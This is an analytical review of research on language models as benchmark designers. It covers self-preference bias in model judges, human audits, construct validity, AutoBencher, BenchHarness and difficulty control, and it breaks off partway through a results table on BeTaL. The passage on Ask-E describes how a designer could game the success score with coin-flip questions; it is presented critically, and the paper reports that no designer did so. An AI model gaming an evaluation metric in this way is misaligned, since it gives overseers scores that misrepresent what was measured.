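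A positive gap isn't necessarily favoritism, because a family's own questions may be easy for every model. *Play Favorites* (2025) makes the same point about models that grade answers, noting that a judge may score its own answers higher because they are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families choose between pairs of answers, and measured how much more support each judge gave its own family than the others. This measure mostly reflected the quality of the answers, with which it correlated at 0.95, so Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi, a weaker family, hardly biased at all. Awuni and colleagues then compared different judges on the same answers, checking, for example, whether Yi's answers got more support from Yi than from the other judges. On this measure, all four families favored their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

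The BenchBench figures allow a similar, rough correction. The whole panel's pass rates show how much easier each designer's questions were than the other designers'. Subtracting that difference from the family's gap gives an estimate of the part specific to the family.

| Family | Own-family gap | How much easier its questions were for the whole panel | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
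| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

All figures are in percentage points. The last column comes from unrounded values and is only approximate. The panel averages include the family itself and may use a slightly different set of items.

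More than half of the GPT gap disappears, and the Qwen gap changes sign. Qwen models did worse on Qwen's questions because those questions were hard, and if anything they did slightly better on them than the rest of the panel. Seven of the eight remaining gaps are between −1.2 and +1.1 points, too small to be evidence of bias in either direction.

Claude is the exception, with two thirds of its gap unexplained. A model might write questions that are unusually hard for itself, but missing data could also be responsible. The published counts for Claude as an answerer include 243 of the 244 surviving questions it wrote, but only 1,540 of the 1,816 questions by other designers. If Claude had failed all 276 missing ones, its accuracy on other designers' questions would drop from 88% to about 75%, and its gap would become positive.

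Other research has found much stronger favoritism. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write passages for a translation test, mainly in languages with little written material, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated the passages. When each model also graded the translations on its own test, it ranked itself first. Part of the advantage came from writing the passages, because even when an independent program did the grading, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own passages than on the other models'. When the model that wrote the passages also graded the translations, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

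Xu and colleagues trace the effect to repetitive writing. In a language it handles poorly, a model reuses a few stock patterns, which are then easy for it to translate. When it had to supply a reference translation with each passage, it also tended to write passages it could translate well. BenchBench's designers wrote in English and Chinese from a shared outline, and verifiers scored most of the answers, so one would expect smaller effects. The effects might be larger in a less common language or with a designer that grades its own test.

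### The human check

In the human audit, the two raters checked 25 questions from each of the six main designers. They scored each question from 1 to 5 for ambiguity, correctness of the answer key, solvability and format, and noted whether it had a fatal flaw. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in five (3.4%) of the 146 questions that both completed.

The raters gave the same verdict on 97.3% of the questions, but they passed nearly every question, so even careless raters would have agreed most of the time. Krippendorff's α, which corrects for this, was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The percentages imply that the raters disagreed about four questions and agreed on only one of the five that any rater said had a fatal flaw.

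Agreement on the 1-to-5 scales was worse, at 0.02 for whether the key was correct and −0.88 for ambiguity, which is far below chance. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to raters using the scales differently and clustering their scores near the top, and they don't rely on those ratings.

The audit makes it unlikely that a large share of the questions are plainly defective. If the audited questions are treated as a simple random sample, finding five fatally flawed questions out of 146 is consistent with a true rate of about 1.5% to 8%. But the audit can't validate the ranking of designers. Llama and Qwen had two fatal flaws each, Gemini had one and the others had none. Doubao had none even though the automatic filter had rejected 12.6% of its questions. Across designers, the rank correlation between the human and automatic rates was 0.46, with a confidence interval from −0.57 to 1.00.

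That matters because the automatic rate depends on a judge's opinion of the questions, and such opinions are only moderately reliable. Balepur and colleagues compared 23 models with human raters on whether questions broke their writing rules. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a Cohen's κ of 0.53 on benchmark questions and 0.33 on questions from student exams. (κ is another measure of agreement beyond chance.)

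### Easy questions and hurried answers

Most of the pass rates in BenchBench are above 80%. In the English computer-science variant, every designer's questions had an average pass rate between 85% and 91%. Questions this easy leave little room for discrimination. Suppose ten answerers have evenly spaced overall scores. An item that the top five pass and the bottom five fail has a discrimination of about 0.87. If nine of the ten pass, the highest possible value is about 0.52, which the item reaches only if the weakest model is the one that fails. If the failure is random, the value is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.52 and 0.52. Some questions that look poorly designed may therefore have been too easy for this panel, and might discriminate well among weaker models.

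The panel also had to answer without showing any work. For a multiple-choice question, each model could write only a single capital letter. This makes automatic scoring easy, but it is a poor fit for the multi-step questions the designers were asked to write. A model that can multiply two large numbers by writing out the steps may fail when it has to answer at once, and its failure counts towards the question's difficulty.

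Models probably don't comply equally with an instruction to give only a final answer, either. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) distinguishes between asking for only a final answer and forcing one, which means writing the opening of the model's answer for it and cutting it off after 16 tokens, the equivalent of a few words. The study compared both conditions with step-by-step answering in 29 models and found that reasoning without being asked changes which models appear to benefit most from reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines a related habit in models with a switch for turning reasoning off, some of which keep reasoning anyway. BenchBench asks for only a final answer but doesn't force one. A model that reasons regardless, or that reasons privately before replying, therefore has an advantage that has little to do with knowing medicine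 or computer science, and discrimination computed on such a panel partly reflects which models ignored the instruction.

### Ten models and a judge

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that ten answerers may not represent the range of models, particularly small or specialized ones. Having only ten also limits precision. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that even tens or hundreds of models can give much less precise item statistics than the large samples used in human testing. Asking the same model again reduces noise in its answers but does not add another test-taker. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that with so few test-takers the standard way of fitting an item response model is usually unstable, and it adds assumptions about plausible values to steady the estimates.

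*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fits such models to 25 benchmarks and concludes, more optimistically, that 12 answerers are enough for stable estimates of difficulty if their abilities vary widely. That is encouraging for BenchBench's difficulty figures. Discrimination is harder to estimate because it depends on which answerers fail as well as how many, and BenchBench's high pass rates mean there are few failures to estimate it from.

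Relying on one judge to grade answers is a bigger concern for the accuracy figures in the grid than for the leaderboard, because mean discrimination uses only verifier-scored items. If a judge favored its own family by as much as Awuni and colleagues measured, and graded 22% of that family's answers, the family's accuracy would rise by 0.7 to 1.8 points. Most of the family gaps are no bigger than that. The true effect is probably smaller, because BenchBench's judge has an answer key, whereas the judges Awuni and colleagues studied were choosing the better of two answers.

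The eight designers are also dated. All are 2025 models, and several are their developers' smaller, cheaper models. The leaderboard is therefore more useful as evidence that designers differ than as a guide to which model to use now.

### Reporting several measures

Besides the size of the panel, Zheng and colleagues list as limitations the reliability of judging open answers and the narrow range of subjects, which excludes physics, law and creative writing. The domain cards also inherit whatever the original benchmarks missed or overemphasized. A gap in CS-Bench would affect every designer, so comparing the designers would not reveal it.

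They advise against reducing a designer to one score. Studies should report validity, discrimination and the stability of rankings separately, along with the mix of formats and the share of answers that a judge graded. Studies should also publish the full grid so that others can look for family effects, and count difficulty in a designer's favor only if few of its questions are broken and the rest discriminate.

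Zheng and colleagues do use a single score for one purpose, comparing design ability with answering ability (the source of their 0.37 correlation). They call it the Design Quality Index:

DQI = Z(discrimination) − Z(broken rate) − Z(negative rate)

Z is how many standard deviations a designer is above or below the average, and the negative rate is the share of items with negative discrimination. The three parts have equal weight, but negative items count twice because they also lower a designer's mean discrimination. On the pooled figures, the index still ranks GPT-5 mini first and Qwen last. Gemini moves from fifth place on discrimination alone to third, ahead of DeepSeek and Doubao, because so few of its questions were broken. A team that can easily discard bad questions might prefer to rank designers by discrimination, while a team that has to use whatever the model writes would care more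 about the broken rate.

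## Choosing what to test

A benchmark designer has to decide which skill matters, which tasks represent it, and what people may conclude from a score. A mistake here can make a benchmark useless even if every item is valid. Suppose an office wants to know whether a model could manage its calendar, and the designer writes 300 questions like the one about March 10, 1900. The answer keys are correct and the items separate strong models from weak ones. But managing a calendar also means noticing that two meetings clash, or asking which Friday a colleague has in mind, so the office learns very little from a score of 95%.

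### Construct validity

Social scientists call the thing a test is supposed to measure a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to language models' capabilities because a capability, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports conclusions about the construct.

Researchers assess validity in several ways. Content validity means that the items cover all the important parts of the construct, which the 300 date questions do not. Predictive validity means that scores predict later performance. A benchmark has convergent validity if its scores correlate with those from other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they correlate less strongly with scores from tests of something else.

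For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as is typical for "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% took some of their items from data that was easy to get. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (κ = 0.52).

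Convenient data can narrow a test without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition. Students sit it without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark that reuses those questions will not predict how well models handle large numbers, which are harder for them.

Their longer example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. They consider it generally valid for grade-school math. But a model can also fail an item by misreading the problem or making an arithmetic error, and a high score is weak evidence of logical reasoning in general.

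The meaning of a score can also change once developers start training for it. In the 2026 blog post *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 suggests imagining a model trained on similar items until it scores 90%, and asking what it still could not do. The post's main example is PostTrainBench, which gives an AI agent ten hours on one processor to improve a small language model. The two leading agents mostly trained the small model on text from a stronger one. Developers at the frontier cannot use that method because they have no stronger model, yet many people read the results as a sign of how close AI is to improving itself.

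### AutoBencher

In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) tried to use a formula for part of the choice. The formula scores how worthwhile a topic is to test, and they had GPT-4 search for topics that scored well.

Let v be the list of the tested models' accuracies on questions about a topic c. The formula has four ingredients:

- Salience is 1 if c belongs to S, a set of topics that people consider important, and 0 otherwise.
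- Difficulty is 1 − max(v), the error rate of the best model rather than of the whole panel.
- Separability is the average distance between a model's accuracy and the mean accuracy.
- Novelty is 1 − ρ(v̂, v), where v̂ is the list of accuracies that a linear regression predicts from the models' results on existing benchmarks, and ρ is a rank correlation.

The aim is then to

maximize novelty + β₁ · difficulty + β₂ · separability, for c in S

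where β₁ and β₂ are weights. Suppose models A, B, C and D score 60%, 80%, 50% and 30% on a topic, and their earlier results predicted the order A, B, C, D. The best model fails 20% of the questions, so difficulty is 0.2. The mean is 55%, and the distances from it average 0.15. A and B have swapped places, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.8 and a novelty of 0.2.

In each round of the search, GPT-4 proposes five topics within a broad subject such as history, and the system discards any that are not in S. GPT-4 then writes 50 questions per topic with help that the models answering them don't get. For factual questions it is given Wikipedia articles, and for math it writes Python code that computes the answer key. A test model answers the questions, and GPT-4 receives its accuracy on each topic before proposing five more. After eight rounds there are 40 topics and 2,000 questions, at a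 cost of about $15. The system then ranks the topics by the formula and keeps the best.

Li and colleagues compared the result with human-made benchmarks, using 17 models of the time. In each cell below, the human-made figure comes first.

| Subject | Novelty | Separability | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05 → 0.39 | 0.031 → 0.042 | 0.103 → 0.440 |
| Economics | 0.13 → 0.43 | 0.011 → 0.026 | 0.056 → 0.321 |
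| Science | 0.22 → 0.39 | 0.020 → 0.031 | 0.400 → 0.475 |
| Multilingual | 0.24 → 0.57 | 0.043 → 0.047 | 0.606 → 0.113 |
| Math | 0.24 → 0.84 | 0.178 → 0.122 | 0.386 → 0.514 |

Novelty rose in every subject. The paper reports that difficulty and separability did too, but its own figures show lower difficulty for the multilingual questions and lower separability for math. In the most striking result, Gemini Pro fell from an average rank of 6 on existing economics tests to 16 on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. OpenChat-3.5, a much smaller model, rose from 8 to 2.

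Such surprises could come from the topic or from oddities in GPT-4's questions. The formula doesn't separate the two, and noisy questions raise the novelty score because they scramble the usual ranking. To check, one author wrote new questions on the chosen topics in history, economics and science without seeing GPT-4's. Averaged over the three subjects, existing benchmarks scored 0.13 for novelty and 0.19 for difficulty, GPT-4's questions scored 0.40 and 0.41, and the author's scored 0.30 and 0.22. So the topics do seem to reveal unusual rankings, but most of the extra difficulty came from how GPT-4 wrote the questions.

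Some of those questions had little to do with their topic. One question in the set on secret societies was to name the victim of a 1963 assassination, and the listed answer was John F. Kennedy. Medgar Evers would also be correct, and neither answer requires any knowledge of secret societies.

AutoBencher leaves salience, the part of the formula closest to deciding what matters, to people. For factual subjects, Li and colleagues counted a topic as salient if the relevant Wikipedia pages had at least 500,000 views. For math and safety, they relied on human judgment. People also choose the broad subject and the weights. Page views are a reasonable measure of public curiosity, but a hospital choosing a model cares about drug interactions even if few people read about them.

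### What models choose when they are free

The writer Rohit Krishnan gave models much more freedom in a contest in May 2026. His blog post about it, *Introducing BenchBench* (Strange Loop Canon), is unrelated to the study by Zheng and colleagues. Each model read a report on existing benchmarks and had to invent a new one that leading models would fail but could in principle solve. Models that didn't succeed received feedback on what had gone wrong and tried again.

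The models could have tested almost anything, but Krishnan found that they all tended towards "bureaucratic forensics", puzzles about documents and rules. GPT-5.4 wrote policy and governance scenarios, GPT-5.5 tasks about following procedures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash questions about freight and tariffs. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the most varied ideas, including finding a path through a space and recovering corrupted data, but it also wrote a task on reconciling the charges in a lease. Claude Opus leaned more towards classic contest problems.

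The winning entry, GPT-5.2's Reimbursement Forensics, is typical. The answerer receives a packet of travel-expense documents, including traps such as voided and duplicate receipts, and must work out, in cents, how much the traveler can claim.

Krishnan suggests that the models favor such tasks because laboratories want models to do messy office work. A simpler explanation may be the assignment, since a long packet with many small rules is an easy way to make a problem that is hard but has a definite answer. If a model handles each of 20 receipts correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent and don't cancel out, it gets the total right for only 36% of packets. That score would mostly reflect the model's consistency over a long list, so an employer would be wrong to conclude from it that the model doesn't know the expense rules.

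This was an informal contest with a handful of models, so it can't show what models generally prefer to test. Krishnan also judged the entries mainly on whether they were hard and solvable, so choosing a more important skill would not have helped a model.

### How most studies fix the choice in advance

Most studies of models as designers leave even less room for choice. Zheng and colleagues gave the designer domain cards and quotas. After each batch of questions, their system checked for unfilled quotas and prompted the designer for more items to fill them. They also measured how far each finished set departed from the assigned mix, so a designer that skipped a topic because it seemed unimportant would have looked worse.

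Other studies set the subject in advance. Zhou and colleagues worked on competitive programming, and Xu and colleagues on translation. In *EvalBuilder* (2026), designers receive models' scores on an established benchmark and try to build a cheaper one that reproduces those scores, so the established benchmark determines what to measure. *ArenaBencher* (2025), a system for refreshing old benchmarks, instructs a model to write questions that "test the same underlying capability and concept" as the originals.

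Choosing which skill to test is therefore the least tested part of benchmark-design ability. Studies that leave it out have the kind of gap in content validity that Bean and colleagues warn about. High scores in these studies are evidence that a model can write good items to a specification, but not that it could have written the specification.

Fixing the subject makes designers comparable. If one model writes history questions and another writes algebra questions, any difference in the results may come from the subject. In the *LivingArena* tournaments (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), ten models wrote questions to expose each other's weaknesses. When the models were restricted to quantitative reasoning, 12.4% of attempts produced a valid question that the opponent failed, compared with 1.4% in the humanities and social sciences, so a designer free to choose its subject could look skilled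 just by picking math.

When models could choose among six subjects in one tournament, their ranking was almost the same as in a comparison that gave each subject equal weight. The correlation was 0.976, and no model moved by more than one place. This does not show that the choice hardly matters, because the models had little reason to specialize. The scoring rule gave less credit for repeated successes in the same subject, and the instructions encouraged exploration. Under the standard instructions, the models spread their questions almost evenly, with an entropy (a measure of evenness) of 2.56 bits out of a possible 2.585, so their choice was close to equal weighting. The rankings also combined skill at writing questions with skill at answering them, and the researchers had already chosen the six subjects.

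Researchers could keep designers comparable by giving them all the same purpose instead of the same subject. For example, they could tell every designer that an office needs a model to manage its calendar, let each one build a benchmark, and see which benchmark best predicts how models perform in the job. That would measure predictive validity, but it would cost far more than having a panel answer questions.

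### Starting from a written request

BenchHarness comes closest to this approach. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system that builds a benchmark from a user's written requirement. A language model splits the requirement into one to three subtasks, searches existing datasets for suitable material, and decides how many items to draw from each. For each piece of material, it then considers two or three ideas for an item, develops one, and reviews and repairs the draft. The system can also test a model on the finished benchmark and use that model's mistakes to guide a harder version.

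The researchers built 16 benchmarks of 200 items each, using GPT-6.1-Sol. One requirement was to test whether models can recognize an animal's breed or species in a picture and apply knowledge about it. BenchHarness produced an item for this requirement with a picture of a German Shepherd and two jobs on a sheep farm. The model being tested has to know that the breed traditionally patrolled the edges of unfenced pasture to keep sheep out of the crops, and choose the job that matches.

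Two people each read 50 items from every benchmark to check whether the items tested the requested capability. A reader accepted an item if at least one step in a reasonable solution needed that capability, and an item failed if either reader rejected it. Three of the 800 items failed, for an average pass rate of 99.6%.

That is a low bar, because an item can pass even if most of its difficulty lies elsewhere, such as in knowing how sheep farms work. The readers also judged items one at a time, so every item could pass in a benchmark of 200 questions about German Shepherds, even though the benchmark would cover almost nothing of what the user asked for.

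Two language models also rated how well each item tested the requested capability, on a stricter five-point scale. Xiong and colleagues used these ratings to compare four designers on the same three requirements, with and without BenchHarness. The table gives each designer's average rating, converted to a 100-point scale.

| Designer | Single agent | With BenchHarness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 90.1 | 99.6 |
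| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.4 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 75.1 | 92.0 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.1 | 86.1 |

Designers apparently differ in how well they turn a request into suitable items, and they differ less when a system guides them through the steps. GPT-6.1-Sol's lead is less certain because the model was also one of the two judges.

Splitting the requirement into subtasks seems important. Without this step, GPT-6.1-Sol's rating fell from 99.2 to 95.8 on a benchmark about artworks, and from 100 to 68.8 on one that pairs photographs with misleading speech and text.

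BenchHarness mostly measures how well a model follows the user's requirements. The animal requirement already specified questions about "breed origins and historical roles" or about species' habits and ecology, and the system's two subtasks were breed history and species ecology. Its instructions also tell the model to preserve the user's explicit requirements. The designer chooses the source material and the situations, which affects how well the items represent the skill, but the user has already decided which skill to test.

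In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) build software-engineering benchmarks from even more detailed requests, which specify the desired items, the data sources and the evaluation procedure. Their system takes about 36 minutes and $0.79 per item. It checks that each item runs, but they caution that "validity beyond execution still needs to be checked".

Users usually want such a tool to follow their request, but that becomes a problem when the request describes their need poorly. If the office with the calendar asks for questions about date arithmetic when it needs to test something else, a designer that follows requests exactly will still write them, and neither the human readers' check nor the judges' ratings would show a mistake.

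## Controlling difficulty

A request for questions about calendar arithmetic doesn't specify how hard they should be, and difficulty depends on which models answer them. The question about March 10, 1900 has a difficulty of 0% if every model on a panel correctly applies the rule about century years, and 100% if none of them does.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* points out that difficulty labels in well-known benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA mainly reflect what people find hard. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared human measures of difficulty with estimates based on language models' answers, and most of the correlations were weak. Counting the steps in a solution may not help much in predicting what models find hard either. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test on Indian financial regulation, annotators used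 the number of reasoning steps to label 406 items easy, medium or hard. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of twelve models.

In BenchBench, Zheng and colleagues set quotas for difficulty levels without saying how many models should fail at each level, so the designers had to guess what "hard" meant.

Controlling difficulty involves several skills. One is labelling, which means predicting how often a certain model will pass a finished question. Another is hitting a target, such as writing questions that the model passes half the time. A third is moving the difficulty on request, so that the questions get harder by the right amount when a team asks for a 25% pass rate instead. A designer whose questions always have a 50% pass rate would hit the first target but miss the second.

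### Labelling

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, had models label questions from a college admission test of reading and writing as easy, medium or hard, and compared the labels with the test's difficulty levels. GPT-5 labeled every easy question easy, but it did the same for 89% of the medium questions and 57% of the hard ones, and it never used the label "hard". GPT-5.4 did about the same. The older GPT-4.1 correctly labeled 43% of the hard questions.

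GPT-5 was better at ordering the questions than at assigning them to the right levels. Its labels had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the true levels, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4.1 at its best setting. It seems to put the boundaries between levels in the wrong place, as one might expect of a model for which nearly all the questions are easy. Asking it to respond as a weak student raised its agreement with the true levels from 0.14 to 0.43 on a version of Cohen's κ that penalizes large errors more.

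Bogdan (2026), in *Atom Learning Model (ALM)*, reports a worse result from two English secondary schools, where a language model wrote mathematics questions and labelled their difficulty. The labels had a rank correlation of −0.01 with pupils' success rates. This does not establish Bogdan's conclusion that a model cannot judge a question's difficulty by reading it, because the system picked questions to suit each pupil. If harder questions went to stronger pupils, success rates would be similar across difficulty levels even if the labels were perfect. Bogdan also argues that a question's difficulty varies by pupil, depending on how many of the required skills the pupil lacks.

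Both studies concern human test-takers, whereas a benchmark designer has to predict how models will do, and seeing past results helps with this. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026), a language model looked at samples of easy and hard questions and proposed explanations for the difference. Together, the explanations predicted the difficulty of new questions at least as well as models trained to do so. When the researchers edited questions to fit or violate an explanation, the measured difficulty moved in the expected direction.

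### Asking for a number

A numerical target is clearer than "hard", but a model may not be able to use it. In *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization*, Tomikawa and Uto (2025) asked GPT-4.1 mini for reading questions with difficulties of −2, 0 and 2 on the scale of the Rasch model, which is the item response equation with discrimination fixed at 1. Under this model, the chance of a pass depends only on the answerer's ability minus the item's difficulty. The answerers were 77 small question-answering systems with a median ability of −0.08. The table compares GPT-4.1 mini's results after it saw ten sets of examples with those of a small Llama model that Tomikawa and Uto trained for the task. The percentages are pass rates for the median answerer, calculated from the equation.

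| Requested difficulty | GPT-4.1 mini | Trained Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (87% pass) | −1.56 (81%) | −1.89 (86%) |
| 0 (48% pass) | −1.55 (81%) | 0.32 (40%) |
| 2 (11% pass) | −1.33 (78%) | 2.18 (9%) |

GPT-4.1 mini wrote equally easy questions whatever difficulty was requested, and giving it thirty sets of examples didn't help. The trained model followed the requested difficulty closely, although its training data came from the same 77 systems used to measure the result. Some of the difficulty of its questions may also be spurious, because a judge found exactly one correct option in only 76% of them, compared with 91% of questions written by teachers.

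A pass rate of one half is a common target. In the Rasch model, an item's information about an answerer is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a pass, which is largest at P = 0.5. Developers who train models on generated problems often aim for the same rate, because a problem gives no training signal if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Pose Problems*, trained a problem-writing model with a reward that includes the term min(p, 1 − p), where p estimates how often the answerer is right. This term is also largest at 0.5. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys several other systems that adjust training tasks to keep success rates within a chosen range.

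A question that one answerer passes 50% of the time may not separate that answerer from another. The Rasch model assumes that stronger answerers are more likely to pass, which may not hold for a given question.

### Ask-E

*ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the designer two answerers and requires a math question that exactly one of them gets right. A single answerer would make the task trivial. If the goal were only to defeat the answerer, the designer could ask it to guess a number between one and a million, and if the goal were only to write a solvable question, the designer could ask for 2 + 2.

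A session has three stages:

1. The designer writes four probing questions, one at a time. After each, it sees both answerers' final answers and a short summary of how they got there. The answerers don't remember earlier questions.
2. The designer writes its final question. It may reuse a probing question that worked.
3. Both answerers attempt the final question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solves it three times to supply the answer key. If Gemini's answers agree with each other and exactly one answerer matches them, the session is a success.

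The designer's own answer doesn't count. Sessions in which Gemini's three answers disagreed did not count as successes, and they made up at most 1% of any designer's sessions.

In one published session, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the designer, and the answerers were a Ministral model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 27 billion. Both correctly answered the first two probes, which asked for the remainder when 2023^2023 is divided by 100 and for the tenth term of a sequence. Gemini then asked how many eight-letter strings of A, B and C do not contain "AB". The Qwen model correctly answered 2,584, and the Ministral model answered 1,393. Both passed the fourth probe, about rolling two sixes in a row. For its final question, Gemini repeated the string problem with six letters drawn from A, B, C and D. The Qwen model correctly answered 2,911, the Ministral model answered 2,397, and the session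 was a success.

Pratt and colleagues used 20 answerers, which form 190 pairs. Each designer had ten sessions with every pair, or 1,900 in total.

| Designer | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.2% |

Chance can move these rates by about two points either way, so Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek are tied, and the bottom two may be tied as well. The designers also ran at different reasoning settings, with low effort for the Gemini models, high effort for DeepSeek, and reasoning switched off for the Qwen models. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro as both a designer and the source of the answer key seems harmless, because regrading every session with Claude Opus 5 changed no rate by more than 0.6 points.

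The weaker designers failed mainly by writing questions so easy that both answerers passed. The lower a designer's success rate, the larger the share of its questions that were too easy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions tended to be too easy for pairs of large models and too hard for pairs of small ones. It did best when one answerer was small and the other large.

Most of Gemini's success depended on knowing something about the pair of answerers. Pratt and colleagues had Gemini write 50 questions without probing and tried each one on all 190 pairs. Only 16.3% of these trials succeeded, and both answerers passed in 81.7%. Ask-E therefore measures both how well a designer experiments and how well it predicts. In the session about strings, Gemini found the weakness by trying questions, then wrote a variation of the one that had exposed it.

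A designer could score fairly well by writing every question at the same middling difficulty, which would suit many pairs by luck. To check for this, Pratt and colleagues compared questions written for a weak pair (Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B) with questions written for a strong one (Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) by giving both sets to another model, Qwen3.5-2B. It failed the strong pair's questions much more often than the weak pair's when a leading model had written them, but there was little or no difference with less capable designers. The leading designers can evidently adjust the difficulty of their questions, at least between two targets that are far apart in ability.

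### What a coin flip would score

If the two answerers solve a question with chances a and b, and their errors are independent, the probability of success is

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = ½ − 2(a − ½)(b − ½)

The table gives some examples.

| a | b | Gap (a − b) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 100 points | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 80 points | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 40 points | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 30 points | 42% |
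| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 50% |

A question that both answerers pass half the time succeeds in half of all sessions, even though it cannot show which of them is better. It scores higher than a question that one passes 90% of the time and the other 60%, which does separate them. This is because, as the right-hand side of the formula shows, the success rate exceeds 50% only if one answerer is more likely than not to pass and the other is more likely than not to fail.

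Pratt and colleagues note that a designer could ask the answerers to flip a coin. They require Gemini to give the same answer three times, which blocks most such questions. With a fair coin, Gemini's three answers would agree a quarter of the time, and exactly one answerer would match them in half of those cases, so the success rate would be 12.5%. But only Gemini's answers have to be stable. Suppose a designer asks whether the total in a difficult counting problem is odd or even. If Gemini can work it out but both answerers have to guess, the question passes the check and has a 50% success rate. Pratt and colleagues saw no designer do this, but they acknowledge that subtler tricks remain possible.

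This affects how to read the paper's main result. Even the best models score below 50%, which the paper presents as room for improvement. A designer that wrote coin-flip questions for every pair would score 50%, more than any of the five models in the table, without distinguishing between any of the answerers. A perfect score would require a question for every pair that one answerer always passes and the other always fails. No such question exists for two equally able answerers, and the formula gives them a maximum of 50%. The room for improvement is therefore smaller than the gap between 44.9% and 100%, by an amount that depends on how many of the 190 pairs are closely matched.

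Coin-flip questions can succeed because Ask-E accepts a correct answer from either answerer. Pratt and colleagues defend this rule in an appendix. They want to avoid relying on an outside ranking to decide which model is stronger, and a model that is weaker overall may still be better at some questions. The weaker answerer was the one that passed in 75 (8.8%) of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 853 successful sessions, and in 9 of 288 (3.1%) where one model was much larger than the other.

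The weaker answerer would be expected to win well under 50% of the successful sessions even if every question were a coin flip, so 50% is the wrong baseline for these numbers. Pratt and colleagues define the weaker answerer as the one with fewer correct answers on the pair's ten final questions. Sessions in which both pass or both fail don't affect the difference between the two totals, so the weaker answerer is the one that won fewer of the successful sessions, and it can never win more than half of them. Coin flips would give it between 24% and 32%, depending on how one counts ties. The observed 8.8% is still far below that, so most of Gemini's successful questions probably did reflect a real difference between the answerers.

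A better score would subtract the sessions that the weaker answerer wins from those that the stronger one wins. Its expected value is

a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b

which is exactly the gap between them. Coin-flip questions would earn nothing, and the question with pass rates of 90% and 60% would earn 30 points. On the published counts Gemini 3.1 Pro would score (778 − 75)/1,900, or 37%. That is too generous, since coin flips would also appear to earn about 18% when the same ten sessions decide which answerer is stronger. Using a pair's other nine sessions to decide would remove this bias, and it wouldn't need an outside ranking.

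Pratt and colleagues also use Ask-E to train a model. They argue that a designer must be more capable than its answerers to succeed at Ask-E, but their benchmark results don't depend on this argument.

### Tuning a task generator

In *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025), the designer chooses the settings of a program that writes the questions and computes the answer keys. In one task, two particles move and turn on a square board, and the answerer must say where they end up. Here the settings include the size of the board, the kinds of moves allowed and the number of moves. The other tasks are finding a sequence of arithmetic operations that turns one number into another, and handling airline bookings in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench.

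Dsouza and colleagues call their method BeTaL, for "Benchmark Tuning with an LLM-in-the-loop". The designer receives a description of the task, the list of settings and a target score, such as 25%. It proposes values for the settings, the program generates a small batch of questions, and an answerer (o4-mini in all the experiments) attempts them. The designer then receives its earlier choices with the scores they produced, and proposes new values. After ten rounds, BeTaL keeps the settings whose score came closest to the target, and the program generates a larger set of questions for the final measurement.

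The targets were 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The table shows how many percentage points o4-mini's score on the final questions was from the target, averaged over the four targets.

| Method | Arithmetic | Board | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 21.2 | 25.4 | 37.3 |
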